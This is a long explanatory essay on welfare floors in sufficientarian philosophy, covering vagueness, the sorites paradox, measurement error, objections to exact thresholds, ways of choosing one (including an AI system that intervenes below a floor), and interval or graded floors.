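# Vague welfare floors and uncertain welfare estimates near the line

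## Welfare floors, borderline cases and measurement error

A welfare floor is a level of welfare below which a person counts as not having enough, so others owe them help or protection. Poverty lines and guaranteed minimum incomes are rough versions that use income as a proxy for welfare. In philosophy, the idea belongs to sufficientarianism, a family of views on which justice is largely about everyone having enough. It also appears in discussions of artificial intelligence, where a floor seems like a way for a powerful system to protect people without controlling their lives.

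A welfare floor's location, written θ in formulas, is the exact level at which the floor is set, such as 40 or 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. People whose welfare is close to θ are the hard cases, for two reasons. First, "enough" is a vague word, so nobody can identify the exact level at which having enough begins, and any θ looks somewhat arbitrary. Second, nobody can observe welfare directly, so a system has to estimate it, with error. Better measurement would reduce the error, but it is much less clear whether it would help with the vagueness.

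### Having enough

Harry Frankfurt's 1987 essay "Equality as a Moral Ideal" set off the modern debate. Frankfurt claimed that what matters morally about a distribution is whether each person has enough. If everyone did, it would not matter that some people had more than others. Philosophers call this the doctrine of sufficiency. Frankfurt was writing about money, and Shields (2012), in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, quotes his explanation that a person has enough money when that person is content with having no more, or could reasonably be content. This sets no amount, and what someone can reasonably be content with is hardly more precise than "enough".

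Shields defends a weaker claim than Frankfurt's. He argues that we have weighty reasons to make sure people have enough, and that once they do, the reasons to benefit them further change in character but need not disappear.

A level alone does not tell anyone how to choose between two distributions. Timmer (2021), in *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, counts the level as one of three elements of a threshold, alongside the reason why reaching it is valuable and the rules for allocating benefits above and below it. Timmer's examples involve four people and a floor at 10:

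| Distribution | First person | Second person | Third person | Fourth person | Number below 10 | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 50 | 500 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 1 | 9 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 14 | 50 | 2 | 8 |

The headcount rule favours the distribution with fewer people below the floor. It ranks B best because the second person has reached 10, even though the first person has 1 and would have had 9 under A. A rule that minimises the total shortfall gives nearly the opposite ranking, with A first, then C, then B. The headcount rule makes good sense in some settings. If everyone below a certain level of health will die, a surgeon should perhaps save as many people as possible rather than spread partial improvements among them. The rule is unpopular as a general guide, and *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026) notes that even some advocates of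 sufficiency reject it for redistributive policy. Timmer thinks they reject it too quickly.

The other rule that matters near a floor is absolute priority, on which any benefit below the floor outweighs every benefit above it. Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, defends a version restricted to non-trivial benefits. Crisp imagines an impartial spectator who feels compassion for people who are badly off, and sets the floor at the level where that compassion stops. Suppose the floor is 25, one person is at 22, and a group of any size is at 26. We can raise either the one person to 24 or everyone in the group to 100. Crisp's principle favours raising the one person. Crisp accepts this result, arguing that there is a special reason to help the worst-off person that does not apply to helping people above the floor.

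If the floor is at 21 instead, the person at 22 is above it and nobody has priority. Crisp calls it plausible to add up benefits above the floor, and on that view the group's benefits of 74 points each easily outweigh the one person's. Moving θ by four points has reversed the verdict without any change in anyone's welfare. Because such rules are so sensitive to where the floor is, the vagueness of "enough" is more than a puzzle about words.

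### A floor inside an AI system

In this design, an AI system has a good deal of influence over people's circumstances and can, for example, pay out money, arrange treatment, find housing or block a ruinous contract. It estimates each person's welfare. When someone is below the floor, θ, it steps in until they no longer are. Otherwise it leaves them to make their own choices, including bad ones. A system built to maximise welfare has no such stopping point, because there is nearly always something it could do to move a person from 85 to 86. Most of the floor's appeal is that it limits both neglect and interference with a single number. But a hundredth of a point can then separate a person the system protects, perhaps against their wishes, from one it leaves alone.

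O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, also argue that optimisation can lead to perverse outcomes. They propose that AI should satisfice, which means aiming for enough on every count rather than the most of anything. This demands more than stopping once some minimum is met. A satisficing system has to meet several thresholds at once, without letting success on one make up for failure on another, and must not push any single objective to the extreme. The thresholds come from the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", a ring-shaped space between a social foundation, below which people's needs go unmet, and an ecological ceiling. O'Neill and colleagues would rather have AI tools that people control than agents that decide on people's behalf, and they would let communities settle by democratic deliberation how much is enough. They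 do not propose a system that intervenes below a floor and holds back above it.

Non-maximising agents have a somewhat longer history. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes agents that try to bring an expected total into an acceptable range instead of making it as large as possible. But a system can also maximise while respecting welfare floors. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) gives each person *n* a separate floor *b*ₙ and treats the floors as constraints. The resulting system maximises a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, with extra weight on exactly those people who would otherwise fall below their floors. Each constraint is an inequality, so the method needs a number for each *b*ₙ and cannot use a vague floor such as "roughly enough".

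Setting a threshold can be easy when there is something to check it against. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to the text that language models produce. It compares a reward model's scores with GPT-4's judgments of which responses were harmless, and arrives at a usable threshold of about −12. The paper reports that choosing a threshold is not particularly difficult in practice. There is no comparable agreed judge of whether a person has enough, and people who know all the facts about someone can still disagree about it.

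### The sorites paradox on a welfare scale

Historians usually credit the sorites paradox to Eubulides, a Megarian philosopher of the fourth century BC. The name comes from the Greek *soros*, a heap, because the original version concerns how many grains make one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives three conditions for a sorites argument. The cases must be ordered along the dimension that determines whether a word applies. Neighbouring cases must differ so slightly that the word seems to apply to both or to neither, which is called tolerance. The word must also be true of the first case and false of the last.

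Welfare supplies such a sorites series without any effort. Line up 7,501 people, the first with welfare of 80.00, the second with 79.99, and so on down to the last, whose welfare is 5.00 and whose life is miserable. Then argue:

1. A person at 80.00 has enough.
2. If a person at 80.00 has enough, so does a person at 79.99.
3. If a person at 79.99 has enough, so does a person at 79.98.
4. The same holds for every later pair, down to 5.01 and 5.00.
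5. Therefore a person at 5.00 has enough.

The first premise is as clearly true as any claim about welfare. Each of the 7,500 conditionals also looks true, because a hundredth of a point is too small to decide whether someone has enough. The argument uses only the most basic rule of inference, which is to conclude "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". Yet the conclusion is absurd. The same argument works equally well in the other direction. If a person at 5.00 does not have enough, and gaining a hundredth of a point never takes anyone from not having enough to having enough, then a person at 80.00 does not have enough either.

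Most philosophers respond by rejecting the general claim that a hundredth of a point never matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports an independent reason to reject it, given by the logician George Boolos: the claim also implies that if a person at 80.00 has enough, so does a person at 5.00, which nobody believes. But if 80.00 is enough and 5.00 is not, then by ordinary logic someone in the row has enough while the next person does not. This is the line-drawing form of the paradox, in which it seems that competent speakers both must and must not draw a line somewhere in the series.

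In conversation, people avoid the difficulty by not going through the series. Philosophers call it a forced march when a speaker has to classify each case in turn. The speaker must either switch answers at some point between two nearly identical people or end up saying that a miserable person has enough. An AI system with a floor cannot avoid the forced march, because it either steps in or does not for each of the 7,501 people. It will therefore treat two neighbours in the series differently, whatever the truth about "enough" is.

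### Arbitrary location, vagueness and noise

Someone might object to a floor at 40 because there is no justification for placing it there, because the word "enough" has borderline cases, or because the estimate of a definite quantity is noisy. Discussions often conflate these problems, but each can occur without the other two.

Suppose a statute grants help to anyone with welfare below 40.00, and instruments that measure welfare without error put Ruth's at 40.20. Her case is neither vague nor uncertain, because the statute uses a number rather than the word "enough" and her welfare is known to be above that number. She complains that the legislators picked 40 because it is a round number and cannot tell her why they did not pick 41. This is the arbitrariness objection, and philosophers have offered several replies to it. Exact wording does not protect a rule from the objection. Asgeirsson,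 in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, reports the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott's argument that precision can itself make law arbitrary, when the precise rule fails to reflect the reasons for having a law at all.

Omar's country has no such number. Its charter promises everyone enough for a decent life, and there are good reasons for that aim. The same faultless instruments measure Omar's welfare at 50.00. Omar is a borderline case because, even though everyone knows his exact welfare, people who fully understand the word "enough" would disagree about whether he has enough, and neither side would be clearly mistaken.

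The last person, Ines, has a different sort of guarantee. When the AI system took over certain decisions, its operators promised her that she would never end up worse off than on that day, and everyone agrees that her welfare then was exactly 52.0. The promise justifies placing the floor at 52.0, and "below 52.0" has no borderline cases. But today's instrument gives an estimate of 53.0, with random error (noise) that has a standard deviation *s* of 4 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution and nobody has other information about her, the chance that she is really below her floor is about 40 percent. With the same reading and *s* = 0.5, the chance would be about 2 percent.

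More precise measurement would solve Ines's problem but would not help Ruth or Omar, who already have perfect measurement. Ruth needs a reason for the chosen figure. Omar's need is harder to identify. If the legislators wrote an exact figure into his charter, he too would be entitled to ask why they chose it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone who stipulates an exact meaning for a vague word has in effect changed the subject, and others can judge the new meaning only by whether it is simple, useful and close to established usage, not by whether it is true. On that view, a designer who sets θ at 47 has not discovered where "enough" begins.

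Real people near a floor will often have all three problems at once, and vagueness and noise can look alike to an observer. The same encyclopedia entry distinguishes relative from absolute borderline cases using the example of a boy who may or may not be obese. His mother cannot tell by looking, so she divides his weight in kilograms by the square of his height in metres and checks whether the result exceeds 30. That test also leaves doubtful cases, so she turns to a weight-for-height chart, which doesn't account for his bones or his ratio of fat to muscle. He is borderline only relative to the tests tried so far if some further test would settle the question, and an absolute borderline case if no possible inquiry would. Noise produces relative borderline cases. Omar is an absolute one by stipulation, but no one using actual instruments can stipulate that, and people may suspect that the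 concept itself is vague only after they have run out of ways to improve the test.

Vagueness also produces arbitrary treatment when an official has to decide. Endicott's example, again in Asgeirsson's survey, is a row of identical defendants whom the law requires the state to prosecute "within a reasonable time". One more day never seems to make a delay unreasonable, yet somewhere in the row a court will let one prosecution go ahead and dismiss the charges against the next defendant. Similar cases are then treated differently, and nobody could have predicted where the break would come. Endicott thinks that the freedom to decide by the purpose of a law sometimes outweighs these drawbacks, so he does not conclude that law should be as precise as possible.

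### Three accounts of vagueness

Philosophers disagree about what is unsettled in a case like Omar's, and the answer affects what a designer is doing when choosing θ.

Epistemicists hold that "enough" has a sharp boundary whose location we cannot know. On this view, one of the 7,500 conditionals is false and Omar either has enough or does not, but we cannot find out which. Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of the view, explains the ignorance by a margin for error: someone can know that 50.00 is enough only if 49.99 is also enough, since otherwise the belief would be right by luck. That condition fails right next to the boundary. The main attraction of epistemicism is that it keeps ordinary logic intact, but it implies that the boundary depends on how people use the word in a way that nobody can work out. Critics also find the view comical, since nobody fears having just crossed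 the exact threshold of old age. It is harder still to accept for moral words, as Asgeirsson reports from the work of Russ Shafer-Landau, because it implies a great many moral truths that no one could ever learn. Applied to a floor, epistemicism means that a designer who picks 47 may have made a mistake that nobody will ever detect. Even a perfect welfare meter would not remove this ignorance, because it concerns θ and not the person's welfare.

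On the supervaluationist account, many exact lines would be reasonable ways to make "enough" precise, and usage has not chosen among these admissible lines. Suppose they run from 40 to 60. A statement is true if it is true on every admissible line, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. So a person at 70 has enough and a person at 30 does not, but "Omar has enough" is neither true nor false, because a line at 45 makes it true and a line at 55 makes it false. "Omar either has enough or does not" is still true, since every line puts him on one side or the other. For the same reason, it is true that some hundredth of a point makes the difference, although there is no particular hundredth of which this is true. Supervaluationists say that only a particular one would amount to a sharp boundary, which many readers find hard to accept. A second objection, which Asgeirsson discusses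 for moral terms in general, is that the account seems to let people settle a moral question by choosing words, when whether to help Omar ought to depend on reasons. *Sufficientarianism and incommensurability* (Cato 2024) develops a formal model directly descended from this account, which uses an interval of sufficiency levels and calls one distribution better than another only if, at every level in the interval, it has fewer people below that level.

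Degree theories replace the choice between true and false with a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose "has enough" is true to degree 0 at a welfare of 40 and to degree 1 at 60, and rises in a straight line in between. Omar, at 50, has enough to degree 0.5. Each step of a hundredth of a point down from 60 to 40 lowers the degree by 0.0005, and on a standard rule for "if", due to the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, the matching conditional is then true to degree 0.9995. On this account, the paradox is persuasive because every premise is wholly true or very nearly so, even though the small losses add up over 2,000 steps until the degree reaches 0. One objection is that degree theorists must explain what being true to degree 0.5 means and why Omar's degree is 0.5 and not 0.48. Welfare also has several dimensions, and if one person is healthy and lonely and another is ill and surrounded by friends, there may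 be no fact about who has enough to the higher degree. Mark Sainsbury objects that a theory with infinitely many degrees has infinitely many sharp lines where classical logic had one, so it repeats a bad idea instead of improving it. Defenders can answer that adding lines can still bring a theory closer to vagueness, as adding sides brings a polygon closer to a circle. A graded floor, at which "not having enough" falls by degrees, can use the same kind of scale without the theory of truth behind it.

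Diana Raffman offers another account of vagueness, which fits ordinary usage well. She holds that a vague word has many equally permissible stopping places in a sorites series. A speaker who stops applying "old" at 33 and another who stops at 32 are both competent, and neither stopping place can bind anyone else. The account fits a welfare floor badly because the θ in an AI system does bind people.

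### Higher-order vagueness

The figures 40 and 60 in these examples are themselves too precise. If the borderline zone ends at exactly 60, then a person at 60.01 clearly has enough and a person at 59.99 is a borderline case, but a hundredth of a point seems no more able to make that difference than to make the original one. We can therefore build a new sorites series for "clearly has enough". This lack of a sharp boundary around the borderline zone is called higher-order vagueness, and it means that some people are borderline cases of being borderline cases. Adding further categories does not obviously help, since each brings new edges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the problem against supervaluationism and against theories with three truth values, and doubts that infinitely many values escape it. An interval floor has two end points where a simple floor has one, and a graded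 floor has points where the gradient starts and stops.

Not everyone accepts that borderline cases can themselves have borderline cases. Crispin Wright regards the phenomenon as an illusion, and Raffman observes that speakers do not talk about borderline borderline cases. Defenders reply that the phrase makes sense, and that people avoid it only because it is confusing, much as they avoid repeating "know" in "she knows that he knows that she knows". Sainsbury concludes that vague concepts have no boundaries of any order. Falling under one is more like being drawn towards a magnetic pole, more strongly in some places than in others, than like being put in a pigeonhole.

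## Philosophical arguments over where a floor should sit

Most vague words do no harm. If two people disagree about whether a man of 181 centimetres is tall, they can give his height instead and lose nothing. Vagueness becomes a problem when a large difference in treatment depends on the word. Suppose a will leaves £100,000 to every tall person in a village. Giving the man's exact height no longer settles the matter, because the executors must either pay him or not. They need a line, and anyone who misses it by a millimetre will want to know why it is there, though few would ask if the legacy were only £1.

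In a welfare floor, "enough" is vague in the same way as "tall" in the will. Welfare rises in tiny steps, but the system's protection takes effect all at once. Critics of floors make two different complaints about this mismatch.

### The arbitrariness and discontinuity objections

The arbitrariness objection is as old as the modern debate. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, finds it in Robert Goodin's comment on Frankfurt, which appeared in the same 1987 volume of the journal *Ethics* as Frankfurt's essay, and in later papers by Richard Arneson and Paula Casal. It can be set out like this:

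1. Anyone who places a floor at θ owes a reason for θ that is not an equally good reason for a slightly higher or lower level.
2. Extra welfare may matter less and less as people have more of it, but its importance never drops sharply at one level.
3. So any reason for θ supports the neighbouring levels just as well.
4. So nobody can justify a floor at an exact level.

Arthur Ripstein had proposed that everyone should have the resources for "meaningful agency". Arneson replied that agency comes in degrees and that no single level of it gives rise to demands of justice. The second premise extends that reply from agency to welfare.

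The discontinuity objection, which Timmer calls the no-threshold objection, is about the size of the change at the floor:

1. A tiny change in the facts that matter morally should not make a huge difference to what we ought to do.
2. A hundredth of a point of welfare is a tiny change.
3. If people below the floor have absolute priority, a hundredth of a point can take someone from outweighing everybody above the floor to having no special claim at all.
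4. So there is no such floor, at any level.

The first premise is Arneson's. Casal finds it strange that people could "suddenly plummet from having absolute priority to no priority whatsoever". Theodore Sider makes a related demand for proportion when he discusses a God who sorts people into heaven and hell.

A floor can be open to the arbitrariness objection or the discontinuity objection without being open to both. Ines's operators promised that she would never fall below 52.0, which is a good reason to put her floor there. But the discontinuity objection still applies in full if the system would sacrifice anything for her at 51.99 and nothing at 52.00. An income tax threshold can be arbitrary without creating a jump. A government that taxes earnings above £12,000 at 20 percent may have no reason to prefer £12,000 to £12,100, but hardly anyone complains, because a worker who earns one pound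 over the threshold pays only 20 pence.

### Replies to the discontinuity objection

Timmer's main answer is that the sudden drop in priority that worries Casal comes from ranking some benefits ahead of others, not from floors. John Rawls's theory of justice, for example, puts basic liberties ahead of equal opportunity, and equal opportunity ahead of the distribution of resources. If a society has fair opportunities but unfair liberties, and its government improves the liberties at the expense of opportunity, anyone whose own liberties are already secure loses priority and may lose opportunities as well. Timmer therefore thinks "priority fetishism" would be a better name for the fault than "threshold fetishism". He argues that a theory can avoid it only if it counts a single thing as important, or several things that nobody can compare.

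This puts other theories in the same position as sufficientarianism, but Arneson can reject those theories too. H. L. A. Hart had already criticised Rawls for giving liberty this kind of priority. Timmer probably also overstates how few theories avoid this position. A theory that weighs liberty against income needs a rate of exchange between them, and that rate can change smoothly.

*Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* gives a more technical reply, using scales with finitely many levels to describe people's situations. A rule is continuous if small enough changes in its input never make its output jump. On a finite scale no change is smaller than one level, so every rule is continuous, and the paper concludes that arguments from continuity are irrelevant in its framework. The mathematics is correct, but Arneson's complaint was about small steps, and a finite scale has those. On a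 scale of whole numbers from 0 to 100, a system can still give up everything for a person at 49 and nothing for a person at 50.

How bad the jump looks depends on what the system gives up. Knight (2021), in *Enough is too much*, sets the floor at 100 and compares a world in which one person has 200 and another has 99 with a world in which both have 100. Absolute priority favours the second world, so one person loses 100 points in order that the other may gain a single point. The verdict stays the same if ten people, or billions, would have had 200. (The second world is also more equal, but sufficientarians cannot appeal to that while someone is still below the floor.)

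Crisp, who restricts absolute priority to non-trivial benefits, could answer that one point is trivial. Knight replies, following Nils Holtug, that this only moves the jump in priority to where benefits stop being trivial. If that happens at 1.00 points, a 0.99-point gain to someone below the floor carries almost no weight, while a 1.00-point gain outweighs any benefit to any number of people above it. The view then requires a second exact line, which is as hard to defend as the first.

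Knight suggests that sufficientarians should give up absolute priority and give benefits below the floor a finite amount of extra weight. This makes verdicts much less sensitive to where the floor sits. In Crisp's example, moving the floor from 21 to 25 switched the verdict from the group at 26 to the one person at 22. Suppose instead that each point below the floor counts *k* times as much as a point above it. With the floor at 25, the one person's gain of 2 points is worth 2*k*, and the gains of *n* people in the group, at 74 points each, are worth 74*n*. Even if the group has only one member, the person at 22 wins only when *k* exceeds 37. With any smaller weight, the group wins wherever the floor is, so moving it from 21 to 25 no longer changes the verdict. However, designers must now choose *k* as well as θ, and Knight concedes that a weighted view has more to specify than one that gives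 more weight to people the worse off they are.

Giving extra credit for reaching the floor, by contrast, makes a person's contribution to the total jump at θ. Timmer defends such credit as long as it is finite. Suppose the floor is 10, Kendall has 9 and Kylie has 8. Raising Kendall to 10 may be worth lowering Kylie to 7, but not to 1. Finite credit limits how much loss to others can be justified by bringing one person up to the floor, but it doesn't remove the jump.

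Shields makes the drop gentler in a different way, by holding that the reasons to benefit people change at the floor but do not disappear. Timmer illustrates this with education. Below the floor, schooling may matter because it is good for a child to be educated, while above it the concern may be whether some children get ahead of others because their parents spent more. *Why not More Equality?* describes Shields as agnostic about inequalities above the floor, whereas other sufficientarians are indifferent to them. Being agnostic does not commit him to saying that people at 50.01 have no claims, so the fall from everything to nothing does not follow.

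A system that protects people for one kind of reason and leaves them alone for another still needs a rule for when to switch. If several reasons fade at different levels, the change may be gradual, and an exact θ is then a simplification. Shields holds that he need not answer the charge of arbitrariness in the context where critics raise it against him. Timmer doubts that everyone who uses thresholds can make this reply, since the reasons for having a threshold may not be enough to set its level.

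### Whether the numbers mislead

Some sufficientarians reply that their critics commit a "numbers fallacy" by using counterexamples that get their force from empty numbers, which have no meaningful content in terms of the sufficientarian view. Told that one person has 99 and another has 100, readers picture two nearly identical people, even though the sufficientarian claims that one of them is deprived and the other is not. The fallacy rests on arithmeticism about value, roughly the assumption that value behaves like a quantity to which one can always add a little more.

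Knight considered this kind of complaint when defending the use of a floor at 100. Sufficientarians use numerical examples themselves, and a critic could make the same point without numbers by describing someone who falls slightly short of some ability. That would be impossible if the abilities were all-or-nothing, but the standard ones come in degrees. The first item on Martha Nussbaum's list of central capabilities, for instance, is being able to live a life of normal length, which can be measured in years. A sufficientarian who refuses to compare people just below the floor with people at it also invites Casal's suspicion that the view depends on leaving the floor ambiguous.

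The reply has some force against a welfare scale with two decimal places, because it is hard to say how a life at 49.99 would differ from one at 50.00. But if the difference means nothing, it cannot justify helping one person and not the other. A designer who calls the numbers meaningless therefore loses the best defence for setting θ at one of them.

### Reasons for a particular level

Other replies try to show that a level need not be arbitrary. Timmer accuses critics of the continuum fallacy, which is inferring that there is no real distinction because there is no exact boundary. Day and night differ even though no instant separates them. This is a good answer to anyone who says that "enough" is meaningless, but it does not answer the argument in the numbered premises. The challenge there is only to give a reason for preferring θ to its neighbours, and it is compatible with people at 5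 and people at 80 being in very different situations. A law that requires headlights after sunset can be imprecise about twilight because switching them on is no burden to a driver.

A purpose might supply the missing reason for putting the floor at one particular level. Timmer imagines that justice depends on whether people are well nourished. Once someone has enough food for that, having more makes no difference to justice, so the floor belongs at the point where she becomes well nourished. This rules out many levels, but it is doubtful that only one remains, because being well nourished is a matter of degree and people's needs differ. In the other article, Timmer raises a similar worry about a calorie threshold, which may not exist in nature or may differ between people.

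In Knight's neater example of a purpose, people need 100 pills to be free of severe pain, and further pills are good only for decoration. Every sensible theory will treat 100 pills as a significant number, because the pills' effect on pain makes the line sharp. A welfare floor is hard to justify in this way, since the pills were themselves a means to welfare. To fix θ by its purpose, a designer would need some further end that welfare serves and that people fully achieve at one particular level of welfare. *What is the Point of Sufficiency?* (2014) sets aside the difficulty of drawing the line and examines what value lies behind it, which is the harder question for welfare.

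The arguments for where to set the floor also conflict. Nielsen (2017) describes a dilemma that critics raise. A high floor, such as one set at contentment, fails to capture the urgency of real deprivation. Lowering the floor captures that urgency but makes it hard to believe that inequality between the very rich and people who barely have enough is irrelevant to justice.

One option is to set two floors. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* reports that Robert Huseby has used a lower one for basic human needs and an upper one for contentment. Each floor then has a clearer purpose, but anyone using both has to justify where each one sits.

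Nielsen has since proposed putting the floor at the point where people have all of some satiable value, meaning a value that can be fully met. Freedom from deprivation may be such a value. There seems to be no important difference between being free from deprivation and being extremely free from it, so nobody who has reached the floor is missing anything that justice should provide. Knight objects that if nobody can exceed the floor, there are no benefits above it for benefits below it to take priority over. Satiability also gives a reason to stop helping people at the floor but no reason to treat helping those just below it as urgent, because if people approach full freedom from deprivation gradually, the last hundredth of a point matters very little.

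### Agreement on ranges

Perhaps an exact line is unnecessary. Timmer argues that good reasons for distinguishing ranges, such as deprivation and sufficiency, can justify a threshold, and that people can agree on which range someone is in without agreeing on the border. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami left many people without food, housing or healthcare. They were below any reasonable line for basic needs, so rescuers could help them without first deciding where the line was.

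The reply works for the tsunami because the people in that example are far from the line. Suppose a million people's welfare is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the admissible lines run from 40 to 60. Every admissible line classifies 800,000 of them the same way, which is enough to show that the floor is not empty. The other 200,000 fall below some admissible lines and above others. Cato's interval model uses this kind of agreement across lines to compare distributions, but an AI system that watches over all million people must also decide what to do about each of those 200,000. Timmer recognises this difficulty and says that the exact level matters more when people disagree about whether someone still counts as deprived.

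Timmer suggests several supplementary principles for people in the overlap between the ranges. Decision-makers could treat these people as though they were below the floor, put the burden of proof on whoever says that a person has enough, or use their own discretion.

If neglecting a person in need is worse than helping a person who has enough, that is a reason to treat everyone in the overlap as below the floor. But this means intervening up to 60, and the upper end of the range is vague too. The precaution also has a drawback when help involves interference, since someone at 58 whom the system stops from signing a risky contract may not see this as the safer error.

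A burden of proof does little for Omar, since no further evidence would settle whether he has enough. Discretion suits an official who hears a few cases and gives reasons for each. In a system with millions of cases, discretion amounts to either a line chosen by the designers or an unplanned pattern of decisions. Timmer grants that critics can ask exactly where a vague threshold begins and ends, but replies that public policy should tolerate some limited arbitrariness. That is reasonable, but the people near the line have to put up with the arbitrariness.

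### Deriving a line

An argument that produced θ would be better. One attempt starts from uncertainty about justice itself. Suppose a legislator has some credence in Robert Nozick's libertarianism, which forbids redistributive taxation even to meet basic needs, and some in theories that require redistribution. She should then maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means rating each policy by how good or bad it is according to each theory, weighting the ratings by her credence in the theories, and choosing the policy with the highest total. Taxing people to meet others' basic needs is wrong if Nozick is right, but avoids a much worse wrong if he is mistaken. Taxing them to make comfortable people more comfortable carries the same risk but does less good if he is mistaken. So she should redistribute up to a certain level and then stop.

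A toy calculation shows how this could yield a number. Let *p* be her credence that justice requires redistribution. If it does, raising a person at welfare *w* by one point has moral value 100 − *w*. If Nozick is right, the tax that pays for the point is a wrong of size 50. She should keep redistributing as long as *p*(100 − *w*) is greater than 50(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.5, she should stop when the person's welfare reaches 50.

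This does justify a location, and it also avoids the discontinuity objection. At 50 the expected benefit of one more point exactly equals the expected wrong, so very little is at stake for anyone right next to the floor. But the location depends heavily on the inputs. At *p* = 0.4 she stops at 25, and at *p* = 0.6 she stops at about 67. Few people could say which of these credences is theirs. The figure of 50 for the libertarian wrong is also hard to defend, because it requires a common unit for theories that differ on what matters. And the calculation covers only taxation. The wrong of overriding a person's own choices might be larger or smaller, which would lead to a different floor.

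Economists have tried to derive the line from general principles for ranking distributions. Chambers and Ye (2023), in *Haves and Have-Nots*, start without any floor and impose four conditions:

- The ranking covers every pair of distributions and is transitive.
- It makes no difference which person has which position (symmetry).
- People whose position is the same in both distributions do not affect the comparison (separability).
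- If everyone starts in the same position and a change to Alice's makes society worse, no change to Bob's can then make it better (sufficientarian judgment).

They prove that a ranking meets all four conditions exactly when there is some set of sufficient positions and distributions with more people in that set rank higher. This is the headcount rule, and its line follows from the conditions, which don't assume one.

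For the main step of the proof, suppose society distinguished three grades of position, high, middle and low. Everyone starts in the middle, and moving Alice to low makes society worse. By sufficientarian judgment, then moving Bob from middle to high cannot be an improvement. But high ranks above middle, and by separability Alice's position does not affect the value of Bob's move, so it must be an improvement. This contradiction shows that there are at most two grades, and by symmetry the ranking depends only on how many people are in each.

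The theorem does not determine which positions count as having enough. The set may be empty or contain every position, unless a further condition rules that out. On a welfare scale, people between 20 and 30 could count as having enough while people at 80 did not. If more is assumed never to be worse, the set includes everything from some point upwards, but that point could be 5 or 95. Chambers and Ye therefore justify neither a location for the floor nor a procedure for choosing one. They show that a headcount with a line follows from a demanding belief. If everyone is at a floor of 50.00 and Alice slips to 49.99, no gain to anybody else, however large, makes the situation better. Chambers and Ye describe sufficientarian judgment as a very strong requirement, and anyone persuaded by Arneson will reject it for that reason.

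### Choosing a line

If no argument determines θ, someone has to choose it. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* criticizes the literature as "almost silent" on how to do this and names only a few exceptions. Crisp leaves the choice to the compassion of an impartial spectator. Nicole Hassoun asks what a "reasonable, free, caring person" would regard as necessary for a minimally good life, and offers recommendations to guide whoever chooses.

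Hassoun's test is more than a procedure, because it tells the chooser what to look for. It would exclude a floor at 5, and probably one at 95. But both tests support a range of locations, since two reasonable, free and caring people could settle on 45 and 55 without either being mistaken, and a spectator's compassion presumably fades gradually as people become better off.

Timmer's proposal is openly political. It builds on reasonable contentment, one of Frankfurt's two tests for having enough, and this test concerns what people can reasonably accept as the limit of what they owe each other. The other test, actual contentment, is a fact about a person that an investigator could discover. A threshold based on reasonable contentment only has to belong to the most plausible conception of justice. It does not have to exist in nature, any more than the priority of liberty does for Rawls. If a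 critic asks why the line is at *T* and not at *T* − 1, a good enough answer may be that a fair democratic procedure put it there. That settles the question provisionally, and the line is legitimate as long as people can challenge it.

This would partly answer Ruth, whose legislators picked 40 because it was a round number. If they were fairly elected and she can campaign for 41, she has a reason to accept the line even though nothing about welfare favours 40. The vote justifies the authority of the number. But a fair procedure could also have produced 5, and most people would think a floor at 5 was wrong, whoever had voted for it. Democratic choice is most convincing when the voters are choosing among lines that are already reasonable, so it also needs an argument about which range of lines is reasonable. It also doesn't address the size of the jump.

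The choice of voting rule matters because people may exaggerate to get their way. Suppose five voters think the floor should be at 35, 42, 47, 55 and 70. Averaging these gives 49.8, and the voter who wants 55 can get exactly that by claiming to favour 81. If the rule takes the median instead, the result is 47, and the same voter can't gain by misreporting. Naming any number above 47 leaves the result at 47, and naming a lower one moves it further from 55. Economists call a rule strategy-proof when nobody can gain by misreporting their view.

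*Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* proves a far more general version of this result. "Enough" may involve several goods, so a floor can consist of alternative combinations, such as good health with some company, or fair health with a great deal of company. The paper shows that when the number of voters is odd, simple majority voting over whole sets of such combinations is strategy-proof, treats voters equally, and adopts any proposal they all agree on. When the number is even, a randomly chosen chair can cast two votes. Surveys could gather similar opinions on where the line belongs without a formal ballot, though respondents would have less reason to think hard about their answers.

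The theorem assumes that each voter has one favourite floor and never prefers a floor further from it to one in between. That is plausible for someone honestly judging what counts as enough, but less so for a voter who wants either a generous floor or none at all because they would consider a stingy one an insult. Like the other procedures, majority voting gives a floor authority without showing that it is correct, since different voters would have chosen a different one.

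Officials must also be able to apply a floor set by vote. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* assumes that everyone can observe and verify what each person has, and it deliberately uses achievements that meet this condition. It treats welfare levels as typically known only to the person concerned. A community could therefore vote for a welfare floor of 47 and still be unable to tell which members are below it.

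## Formal models that replace the single line with a range or a gradient

A community that votes for a floor at 47 could almost as well have chosen 45 or 52. Some philosophers and economists conclude that a floor should not be a single number. An interval floor keeps every admissible line and ranks one distribution above another only if it ranks higher on all of them. A graded floor treats "not having enough" as a matter of degree, which falls from 1 to 0 as welfare rises. Both models can use the same lower and upper levels, but they can lead to different verdicts on the same case.

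### The interval floor

Cato proposes the interval floor to answer the charge that sufficientarians demand extreme sacrifices. Suppose the floor is 10 and two people have welfare of 9 and 10,000. The headcount rule ranks this distribution below one in which each has 11, because nobody would then be below the floor. But the poorer person would gain only 2 points from the change, and the richer one would lose 9,989.

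Cato's rule replaces the line at 10 with a range of lines, from a lowest line *L* to a highest line *H*. Let *N*(θ, *w*) be the number of people in distribution *w* whose welfare is below θ. Under the rule, *w* is better than *v* exactly when *N*(θ, *w*) is smaller than *N*(θ, *v*) for every θ from *L* to *H*.

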